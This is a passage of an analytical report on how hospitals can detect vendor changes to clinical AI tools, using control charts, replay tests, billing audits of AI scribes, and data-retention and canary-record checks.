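| 7 | 18% | 82 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 13% | 87 | +5 | 8 |
| 9 | 17% | 83 | +1 | 9 |
| 10 | 19% | 81 | −1 | 8 |
| 11 | 14% | 86 | +4 | 12 |
| 12 | 16% | 84 | +2 | 14 |
| 13 | 15% | 85 | +3 | 17 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the eighth day of the change, although no single day looks unusual. With 100 patients a day, the daily urgent share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A chart that judged each day separately, with the common limit of three standard deviations, would raise an alarm only if the share fell below 8%, and the lowest day in the table is 13%.

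The chart also suggests when the change began. The total was last at zero on day 5, so day 6 is the best estimate.

A higher h produces fewer false alarms but detects real changes later. The following averages assume that the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Alarm limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a 4-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39 days | 4 days |
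| 12 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 16 | 11 months | 8 days |
| 20 | 2.5 years | 10 days |

Raising h from 8 to 20 delays detection by six days but makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer, which is worthwhile for most hospitals. However, a hospital usually runs more than one chart. With 20 charts and h set at 16, it would get a false alarm about every 17 days. False alarms would also be more frequent than in the table because real data vary by more than chance alone, since Mondays differ from Sundays.

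Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With h at 16, the average delay is about 27 days for a 2-point fall and about 11 weeks for a 1-point fall. A vendor that retuned its tool in small steps could therefore avoid an alarm for some time, but the total would eventually reach the limit if the hospital kept m fixed. If the hospital recalculated m from each month's data, it would keep accepting the latest step as normal.

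The same chart works for outcomes when they arrive quickly. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead, and charted the gap between its forecasts and the actual readings. With one new patient at each time step, the alarm came five steps after the relation between the inputs and blood pressure changed. Detection would be slower for most clinical models, because the simulated change was fairly large and each forecast could be checked after only 15 minutes.

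### Other causes of an alarm

COVID-19 showed how far alert counts can move because patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that Epic's sepsis model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the counts from three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

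| 24 hospitals combined | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have had alerts, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to about 14%. But the daily number of alerts also rose by 43%, so the remaining patients must have set off more of them. Wong and colleagues attribute the increase to the pandemic and report nothing to suggest that Epic had changed the model. They did not test whether the alerts were accurate.

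The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many. A control chart would probably have flagged the problem too, but neither the nurses' reports nor the chart could have shown whether the patients or the software had changed. The right response to so many alerts may be the same in either case.

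Seasons and weekdays cause smaller movements of the same kind. A hospital with a few years of data can predict the normal figure for a Monday in January and chart how far the actual figure differs from it. This removes the regular pattern, but an unusually early flu season will still show up in the chart.

Changes to equipment or records systems can alter an AI's inputs. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists describes an AI tool that reads breast scans. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography system, the share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly 50%, because the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. Staff set a new threshold for the upgraded system, and the recall rate returned to an acceptable level. An earlier draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, says this was a retrospective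 evaluation, so the extra recalls may never have reached patients. To the hospital, the effect would have looked just like the vendor lowering the AI's threshold. A new template in the medical records system could cause a similar jump if it changed which symptoms nurses record.

Clinicians' responses to a model can also change the data that it and other models depend on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated one model that predicts death and another that predicts acute kidney injury, in three situations:

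- A hospital used the death model and then retrained it on the resulting records. After one retraining, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, meaning its ability to leave alone the patients who were not going to die.
- A hospital used the kidney model and then built a new death model. The new model had 8% to 15% less specificity than it would have had otherwise.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

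When doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the record shows someone who had the signs of danger but survived. A model trained on enough of these records learns to underestimate the danger those signs indicate. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* calls such models "victims of their own success".

The ranges are so wide that the simulation can't reliably predict how large the effect would be in a particular hospital. But it shows that a vendor could make a model worse by retraining it honestly, and that installing one vendor's product could make another's deteriorate. The researchers recommended recording when predictions influence decisions, which would also help a hospital rule out this explanation before accusing a vendor.

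### Ways to separate the causes

The quickest next step after an alarm is a replay test, because the patients in the audit set do not change.

| | No flips in the replay test | Flips in the replay test |
|---|---|---|
| **Live outputs have moved** | Patients, records or staff are the likelier cause | The system has changed and may explain the movement |
| **Live outputs are steady** | No sign of a change | The system has changed, but few patients are affected or another change offsets it |

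In the mammography case, a replay test with scans from before the upgrade would have found no flips, which would have indicated that the images had changed rather than the vendor's AI. But finding no flips is weaker evidence if the audit set lacks the kind of patient that a change affects. The hospital can reduce the risk of missing such a change by also re-running the AI on data from a few hundred real patients seen in the weeks before the alarm, provided it stored their complete inputs and outputs.

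The size of the effect matters as well as its presence. If the share of live cases marked urgent fell by 4 percentage points, and the change found in the replay test, adjusted to match the hospital's usual mix of patients, accounts for only 1 point, something else caused most of the fall.

The shape of the movement is another clue. An update usually takes effect on one date and produces a step, whereas an aging population or a slow change in practice produces a slope. But the mammography upgrade caused a step without any action by the AI's vendor, and a vendor could introduce a change gradually. A step is most useful when the hospital can match its date to a log of everything that changed, including new forms, scanners and treatment guidelines as well as the vendor's releases. Even then, a match can be a coincidence. If a hospital makes four changes a month at random times, a given three-day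 window has about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

British law already requires part of such a log. Since October 2024, hospitals have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must include the current version and the year of installation. The Royal College suggests adding other AI devices. A year is too imprecise to match with a step on a chart, so a hospital that wants to investigate changes should record the day and, where it can, the settings.

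Comparing hospitals gives stronger evidence if they received the same update at different times, for example if hospital A received it in March and hospital B in June.

| Share of patients rated urgent | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (updated in March) | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Hospital B (updated in June) | 24% | 22% | 19% |

Between February and April, the share fell by 5 points at A and 2 points at B. If the end of winter lowered the share by 2 points at both hospitals, the update accounts for the other 3 points at A. Between April and July, the share fell by 3 points at B after its own update and stayed level at A. A seasonal change or a new national guideline would be unlikely to affect the two hospitals in the same order as the update.

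The comparison uses changes within each hospital because hospitals differ in the thresholds they need, as the sepsis studies found. It can still be misleading if the hospitals that update first also differ in other ways, for example because they were already reorganizing their emergency departments. If the vendor updates all its customers at once through a single cloud service, only hospitals that use a competitor's product can serve as a comparison.

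The most precise method is to run an archived version beside the live one and give both the same patient data. Suppose the urgent share has fallen from 20% to 15%, and the archived version rates 18% of the current patients urgent. Changes in the patients or their records then account for 2 percentage points of the fall, and the difference between the versions accounts for the other 3. Because both versions rate the same patients, daily variation in patients largely cancels out, and a few days of data may be enough.

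This method requires a contract that gives the hospital access to the old version, and the vendor may have no practical way to keep that version running. For example, the vendor of an AI scribe cannot preserve a language model that its supplier has withdrawn. The hospital also has to check that the archived version is genuine, which it can do by running the original audit set through that version. If the model is deterministic, it should reproduce the stored outputs exactly.

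If there is no archived version, independent models can provide a rougher comparison. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a system that monitors an AI for detecting brain bleeds in real time, using an ensemble of other models. If the commercial tool began to disagree with the ensemble more often, the hospital would have reason to investigate, though unusual patients could also increase disagreement.

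### How many hospitals monitor their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after installation, but many check only some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a national survey from 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their medical records systems.

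| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Check at least some models | Check all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

Only about four in ten of all hospitals, then, used predictive AI and monitored all or most of it. Among users, 18% did not know whether their hospital did any monitoring. The 58% may be too high, since hospitals reported on themselves and about half of those surveyed did not respond. The question also covered any evaluation after installation, so a hospital could answer yes after a single review, which would not reveal a change that the vendor made a year later.

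Hospitals' use of AI, especially AI scribes, has since grown quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 73% used it to document consultations. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from a company other than their medical records vendor. The paper does not cover monitoring, so it does not show whether checks have kept pace.

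Hospitals may lack adequate environments for testing models. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders and finds significant gaps in validation and testing environments. UPMC, a large health system in Pennsylvania, has built a platform where it tests outside companies' models on de-identified patient records before using them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. A hospital with such a platform could reuse it for replay tests, but few small hospitals could afford to build one.

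Feng and colleagues note that a vendor can draw on data from many hospitals but has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. They expect hospitals and vendors to share the monitoring and recommend that each hospital set up a dedicated team. To detect a covert change, the hospital needs to keep its own counts, because a vendor that hid the change could also leave the relevant measure off its dashboard.

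### The British radiologists' guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospital departments to be especially vigilant after any change to an AI model, a scanner or image-processing software, and to compare outputs from before and after the change. It also lists questions to ask suppliers, including how they communicate updates, whether they retest performance afterwards, and whether they collect incident reports from all their customers and share them.

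A case study in the Royal College's guidance shows why a comparison is necessary. After an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans, a hospital audited scans that both versions had analyzed. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up plan. The guidance does not state which version was right, but a department can detect such a change without knowing that. For tracking change over time, the Royal College accepts comparisons without expert review of every case, as long as the department uses the same method throughout.

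Under the guidance, each department sets its own sample sizes, audit frequency and thresholds for action. This makes sense for tools with very different risks, but a department that audits 20 scans a year could follow the guidance and miss most changes. The guidance also excludes productivity tools that don't work with images, so it does not cover AI scribes.

The Royal College runs a voluntary registry of AI tools in use. It asks departments to report new tools and share audit findings, and hospitals can use it to find others with the same product and compare update dates with them. If one department sees recall rates jump, it can ask whether the same thing happened elsewhere. A jump at every hospital with the new version would be much harder to attribute to local patients. The registry would be more useful for this if it recorded versions and exact installation dates.

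Similar cooperation may develop in the United States. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the safety nonprofit ECRI said in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help develop a method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

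## Detecting a shift toward higher billing in clinical notes

An AI scribe produces no scores or alert rates for a hospital to track, but the hospital can track the bills based on its notes. If a vendor retuned a scribe to favor revenue, coding intensity would probably rise, with more diagnoses or higher visit levels for comparable patients. Coding intensity is already rising in the United States, and insurers, hospitals and software companies disagree about why. An audit can therefore start with a count of diagnoses, but it needs further evidence to attribute a rise to a change in the scribe.

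### From a note to a bill

US doctors bill most office visits at a level from 1 to 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels. The level usually depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were, and the note is the evidence for it. If a doctor renews a prescription for a patient with one stable chronic illness, the note typically supports level 3. One more sentence showing that the doctor also dealt with a second chronic illness can raise that to level 4.

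For hospital stays, insurers mostly pay a set amount that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many groups have tiers. A secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move a patient into a higher tier if it counts as a complication or an accompanying illness. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a patient admitted for a stroke whose record also lists kidney disease. Insurers pay more for the higher tier on the assumption that such patients need more care.

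In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses also raise a member's risk score, and with it the government's payment to the insurer, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief*. The doctor or hospital gains only if the insurer shares that money under their contract.

### Where software can raise the bill

A scribe or coding tool can influence the bill at four points:

- **Prompts to the clinician.** A message can ask whether the patient also has a particular condition. Hospitals used reminders of this kind in Epic's software long before AI scribes, as Dai and colleagues note.
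- **The wording of the note.** A doctor might say that a patient's blood count is "a bit low", and the scribe might write "acute blood loss anemia", which a hospital can bill for. Clinicians in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* valued scribes partly for capturing the language that payment rules require.
- **Secondary diagnoses.** Coding tools scan notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems for conditions that nobody has billed.
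- **Suggested codes.** According to the Advisory Board (2026), a health care research company, scribes often suggest codes that physicians might not have included on their own.

Each of these has a legitimate use, because busy doctors leave things out. A vendor could also shift any of them after the sale without changing what the doctor sees on the screen. For example, a tool that proposes a diagnosis of anemia when hemoglobin falls below 10 could start proposing it below 11. Doctors would get more suggestions, each supported by a real laboratory result.

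Vendors openly sell these products as a source of revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor that advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician and another that promises a five-to-one return. *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the scribe company tied its fees to customers' clinical, operational and financial results. A vendor with such a contract may earn more when its customers bill more. This gives it a motive to retune its product, but isn't evidence that any vendor has done so.

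### The insurers' estimates

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) describes the analysis, which used the insurers' own claims. About 70% of the extra cost, roughly $650 million, came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, that moved patients into higher-paying groups. The association said a single laboratory value can be enough to suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for AI to find.

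The association linked the increase to AI because it came as more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. That link rests on timing alone, and the association's staff were fairly careful about it. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president, said that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the patient's condition justifies, was the more likely explanation. The analysis named no hospitals or vendors and did not establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

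In a more detailed study, which the same group of insurers published in March, Wennberg and colleagues analyzed claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted how many stays hospitals coded as complex. They then separated the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth from the rest.

| | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays coded as complex** | | |
| Fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
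| Other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| **Maternity stays coded with anemia from blood loss** | | |
| Hospitals where this code grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| **Maternity stays with a blood transfusion** | | |
| Hospitals where the anemia code grew by more than 30% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the study attributes about a fifth of that increase to coding. HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance professionals, reported the insurers' total for the three years as $2.3 billion, with $663 million for hospital stays and the rest for outpatient care.

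The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, without checking which of them used AI, so some contrast between the groups was certain, and hospitals that had under-recorded illness in 2022 had the most room to grow. The upward trend also predates the tools. The study cites research that found it in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, when human coders searched the charts.

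### Studies of AI scribes

The most careful peer-reviewed evidence comes from the University of California San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians who adopted one of two commercial scribes with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. They measured relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare and many insurers use to price doctors' services. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week.

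The increase per visit was only 0.04 RVUs. At that rate, a physician with 20 visits a week would gain 0.8 RVUs, so most of the weekly increase probably came from seeing more patients. This suggests a modest effect on coding at UCSF, but physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and the study covers a single health system. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often, so a hospital that relied on denials as a warning would not have noticed the increase.

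Other reports show larger effects, but many come from companies with something to sell. Dai and colleagues collected the first three in the table, and HIT Consultant reported the last.

| Organization | Reported change with a scribe | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside Health | 11% more RVUs for physicians' work; 14% more risk-score diagnoses per visit | Published by the vendor, Abridge |
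| Northwestern Medicine | More high-level visits on average | Report by Microsoft, the vendor's owner, and Northwestern |
| Texas Oncology | Diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 | 2024 study |
| McLeod Health | Net gain of $1,004 per provider per month, with a shift in visit levels | KLAS Research case study of the vendor Suki |

Trilliant Health, a health care data company, studied six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. According to HLTH (2026), it found a shift toward higher-level visits in every system, based on claims from all types of insurer between 2018 and 2024. The rules for choosing a visit level changed in January 2021, so part of the shift could be unrelated to scribes.

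The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, has also concluded that AI is raising costs. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes the institute's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, as mainly a plan for changing how the US health system tests and pays for AI. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports the institute's finding that scribes and billing tools increase spending, with the example of one system that gained $1,004 per provider per month. That figure matches the McLeod case study exactly, so it is probably the same evidence and should not count twice.

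An earlier Peterson report drew on a January 2026 workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, software companies and federal agencies. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, told the Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity, "One hundred percent." Axios also reported that the insurers and providers in the group agreed. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the providers had little reason to exaggerate. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, was more cautious in July. Its *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) concludes that the tools' accuracy may be difficult to verify and that their overall effect on spending is uncertain.

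None of these studies shows a vendor retuning a product after sale. They compare periods before and after a hospital adopted a tool, or hospitals whose coding grew at different rates, but not successive versions of a product. A rise in billing that began when a hospital installed a scribe could come from the product working as advertised.

### Sicker patients, better records or unnecessary diagnoses

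Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease and simpler care moving out of hospitals. It also cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a common measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. The index is weak evidence because hospitals calculate it from diagnosis groups that coding affects, so it would also rise if they coded more secondary diagnoses for identical patients.

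The association has better support for its claims that changes in coding rules have altered billing patterns and that insurers have also done some upcoding. It cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. The insurers' record is a reason to want figures from another source, though it does not refute their analysis of hospitals.

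Billing companies, however, say that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the real problem is the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Late note-writing could cause such under-documentation. A Riverside Health representative told Healthcare Brew that clinicians often finish their notes long after the appointment, forget part of what they discussed and so fail to bill for it (*The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*).

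Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but he also said some conditions "clinically just don't really matter", even though they raise the payment. A diagnosis can therefore be correct without improving the patient's care. Three measurements help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation for more diagnoses | Treatment across all patients | Newly coded patients who meet the clinical criteria | Newly coded patients whom staff examined or treated for the condition |
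|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are sicker | Rises | Most | Most |
| Doctors used to leave the condition out of the record | Flat | Most | Most |
| The tool adds real conditions that did not affect care | Flat | Most | Few |
| The tool adds conditions that patients do not have | Flat | Few | Few |

The insurers' main argument is that diagnoses rose while treatment did not. That is good evidence against the hospitals' explanation that patients were sicker, but not against the billing companies' explanation that records improved. If doctors had always transfused the patients who needed blood but failed to record the anemia, better records would also produce more diagnoses and the same number of transfusions. Milder anemia may need only iron tablets, which an insurer may not see on a hospital's claim.

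The maternity figures suggest that both sides may be partly right. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals coded anemia about half as often as the others, so they may well have been missing cases. By 2025 they coded it 1.5 times as often as the others. If the other hospitals' rate of 8.2% were correct for everyone, about 4 points of the 8-point rise would be catching up on missed cases and the other 4 would be excess coding. Nobody knows whether 8.2% is correct, and the two groups may treat different kinds of patients.

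Auditing charts can show whether diagnoses are supported, which claims data alone cannot. One Blue Cross insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded with this anemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met established criteria. This is the strongest evidence of unsupported diagnoses in the insurers' study. But the insurer chose an extreme case and did the audit itself, and Wennberg and colleagues report no comparable audit of charts from 2022. Without one, it is unclear whether the diagnoses had become less accurate or only more numerous.

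### Comparing notes with recordings

A hospital can detect a shift toward higher billing better than an insurer can because it has the charts and, with an AI scribe, may have recordings of the visits. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. To detect a vendor's change, the hospital needs to run the same audit on visits under the old version and the new one.

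1. Draw a random sample of visits from each period, with a similar mix of clinics and of new and returning patients.
2. Remove the dates and version numbers, so that reviewers cannot tell which period a visit came from.
3. List every diagnosis in the note and find where the doctor or patient discussed it in the recording.
4. Check the chart for evidence that someone examined, tested, monitored or treated the condition.
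5. Compare the scribe's draft with the signed note, to see whether the software or the doctor added each diagnosis.

The fourth step matters because US coding guidelines let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis only if it affected the patient's care, for example by leading to tests, treatment, extra nursing or a longer stay. The recording alone is not enough, because a doctor may examine a swollen leg without describing it aloud, and a laboratory result may arrive after the patient has left.

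Suppose reviewers obtain these results for a scribe before and after an update:

| Diagnoses per 100 visits | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, tested, monitored or treated | 270 | 280 |
| Only mentioned | 25 | 65 |
| No support in the recording or chart | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **300** | **360** |

The notes contain 60 more diagnoses per 100 visits, but only 10 of them reflect care the patient received. Another 40 are conditions the patient only mentioned, such as an old knee injury, and 10 have no support. A hospital that counted only unsupported diagnoses would miss most of the change, because its count would leave out the 40 mentioned conditions.

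The reviewers should also sort the additions by whether they affect payment. A scribe tuned for completeness should add details that don't raise payment too, such as a patient's hay fever. If nearly all the additions raise a visit level, a payment group or a risk score, the vendor's claim that it tuned for completeness becomes harder to believe. The reviewers can check whether a coding tool ever suggests billing less, since an accurate one should sometimes find that a doctor has chosen too high a level.

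This audit requires recordings and drafts that the hospital may not have. If the vendor deletes recordings after a few days or weeks, the hospital cannot go back to visits that used the old version once it becomes suspicious. It needs to keep a small random sample of recordings from the start, with patients' consent and a deletion date. It also has to save the drafts, because a signed note alone does not show what the software wrote.

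### How many visits the comparison needs

Reading notes against recordings is slow, so a hospital will probably look first at billing data. Suppose 40% of visits were at level 4 or 5 before an update, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 44%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of visits it needs in each period is

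n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the old share and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2464) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,400.

| Rise in high-level visits | Visits needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 44% | 2,400 |
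| 40% to 42% | 9,500 |
| 40% to 41% | 38,000 |

Twenty doctors who each see 60 patients a week would reach 2,400 visits in two weeks, while one doctor alone would need 40 weeks. Halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the number of visits needed to detect it, so a vendor could hide a 1-point change from a small clinic but could not hide it for long from a large health system. The formula treats every visit as independent, but visits to the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the hospital should include the same doctors in both periods and allow for some extra visits.

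A statistically clear rise may not be due to the update, since many US coding changes take effect in January or October. Doctors who don't use the scribe can serve as a comparison group, as they did at UCSF. The comparison adds chance variation, so detecting a 4-point difference between the two groups' changes would take roughly 4,800 visits per group in each period.

A replay test needs far fewer cases, because both versions process the same consultations. Suppose the new version raises the suggested visit level in 6% of recordings and lowers it in 2%, a net rise of 4 percentage points. About 390 recordings would give the same 80% power. If the scribe does not suggest levels, a professional coder who doesn't know which version wrote each note can assign them. The replay test doesn't measure how doctors respond to the suggestions, so the billing data are still needed.

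Whichever method it uses, the hospital should count the codes it billed, not the money it received. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. After such a change, a hospital's revenue could stay flat while its coding intensity rose.

### Who has a reason to look

A hospital that finds a shift toward higher billing may have to give up the income. At McLeod's rate of $1,004 per provider per month, a health system with 500 providers would gain about $6 million a year. Its finance department would see the gain as a return on the software, and its doctors would notice that they spend less of the evening on paperwork. Billing federal programs for unsupported diagnoses can create liability under the False Claims Act, which gives the hospital a reason to worry about them.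 But that worry may lead it to check individual claims for errors without asking whether the vendor changed the product.

Dai and colleagues suggest that hospitals turn off automatic acceptance of a scribe's diagnoses and judge vendors by clinical and operational results instead of higher visit levels. Assigning the audit to staff whose budget does not depend on the revenue would also help, as would deciding before an update how large a rise in billing will trigger a chart review.

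Insurers have the opposite incentive and much less information. They see the diagnosis codes, visit levels, dates and billed treatments in claims. An insurer with data from many hospitals can spot one whose coding jumps while its neighbors' stays level, or a diagnosis that becomes more common without the usual treatment. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes a rise of more than $2.6 million in the cost of a blood condition in new mothers between 2021 and 2024, while treatment stayed relatively flat. It also describes patients coded with sepsis who did not receive the usual treatment.

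Claims do not contain the recording, the scribe's draft or the software's version number. From claims alone, an insurer therefore cannot tell whether a jump in billing came from a vendor's update, a new tool, a training course for doctors or a hospital's decision to code more thoroughly. The insurer can request charts, but that is slow and expensive. Automatic payment cuts are a poor substitute, and the American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse them on appeal, after hospitals have spent money contesting them.

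An insurer could separate these causes more easily if it knew when several hospitals' AI systems were updated. But hospitals are unlikely to volunteer those dates, because the insurer might use them as evidence to reclaim payments.

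## Detecting a shift toward collecting more patient data

A shift toward higher billing eventually shows up in insurance claims, but a vendor can collect more patient data without changing a note or a bill. It might want to train new models, develop other products or sell the data to outside companies. The hospital's chance of noticing depends on whether the vendor collects more data, keeps data longer or uses existing data for a new purpose.

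| Change | Example | What the hospital can see |
|---|---|---|
| The product collects more | A scribe starts recording before the doctor enters the room | Longer recordings, new fields, new questions |
| The vendor keeps data longer | Recordings once deleted after 30 days stay on its servers for a year | Old recordings that still open, but no hidden copies |
| The vendor puts stored data to a new use | It trains a billing model on recordings made for clinical notes | Usually nothing |

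### Checking what leaves the hospital

The simplest check is an inventory of the data the software collects. When the hospital accepts the software, it lists every field the software requests from the medical records system and every recording or image the software sends to the vendor. After each new version, the hospital makes a new list and compares it with the first. If a triage tool began requesting home addresses, for example, the request would normally appear in the records system's logs.

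The vendor may have a good reason for the new field, and the hospital can test the explanation by running its audit set twice, once with the field filled in and once with it blank. If no output changes, the tool probably doesn't need the field for its recommendations, although it might still matter for rare patients.

For an AI scribe, the inventory should include when each recording starts and stops. The hospital can also check this against network traffic, because encryption hides the contents of traffic but not its volume or destination. A scribe that sends speech at 32 kilobits per second would produce about 4.8 megabytes in a 20-minute visit. If the app began recording five minutes earlier, the average would rise to 6 megabytes, and a hospital that tracked megabytes per visit would soon notice the 25% increase. Ten new text fields might add only a kilobyte, which is too little to notice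 in the traffic, so the hospital still needs the inventory.

Traffic checks also produce false alarms. A new destination may be the vendor's new data center, and a different way of compressing audio changes the amount of data sent without changing what the app records. The checks also miss what a doctor's phone sends over a mobile network, because that traffic bypasses the hospital's equipment. Technicians can often decrypt the traffic on a test phone and read what the app sends, but some apps block this.

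The hospital can also count the questions that serve no documented clinical step. Reviewers list every question the product prompts staff to ask and match each one to a diagnosis, a treatment decision, a safety check or a required report. If a template grew from 30 questions to 36 and the number without a match rose from two to eight, unmatched questions would account for all the growth, which would need explaining. Reviewers should judge a question by its documented purpose rather than by how often the answer matters, because a question about past reactions to anesthesia may matter in only one visit in a thousand. The count would miss questions that have a recognized clinical use but also benefit a company, such as Practice Fusion's questions about pain, from which Purdue profited.

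### Testing retention and deletion

If a vendor promises to delete recordings after 30 days, hospital staff can try to open a test recording on day 31. If it opens, the vendor has kept it, but if it doesn't, the vendor may still have a copy outside the app. Testing deletion on request has the same weakness.

The US Federal Trade Commission brought charges against the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly called Vitagene, over promises of this kind. It said the company had failed to remove customers' data from its servers on request and to destroy DNA samples soon after analysis. A customer might have noticed that old results were still online, but could not have checked whether a laboratory still had their sample. The final order required 1Health to tell its contract laboratories to destroy samples they had held for more than 180 days.

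### Marked test records

A hospital can plant fake records to detect whether patient data is being passed on. The easiest to plant is an invented patient with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a marketer writes to that address, someone has passed the record on. Using a different address for each vendor helps to identify the source. But this method fails if the vendor removes contact details before selling the data, or if the buyer never writes to anyone.

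Finding out whether a vendor trained a model on the hospital's records is hard. A membership inference test looks for signs that a record was in a model's training data. It usually checks whether the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, is lower than it would be if the model had not been trained on that record. A low loss on a real clinical note is weak evidence by itself, because the model may have learned the same phrases from other hospitals' notes.

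*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your* (2024) explains how a planted record, called a canary, avoids this problem. The hospital writes 1,000 invented sentences of the same kind, picks one at random, puts it in a test consultation and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, someone measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the vendor never trained on the planted sentence, it is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance that it has the lowest loss is

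p = 1/1,000 = 0.001.

Because the choice was random, the 999 unused sentences are a fair comparison. The same paper also accepts as proof a watermark placed in the training data or a substantial piece of the data recovered from the model.

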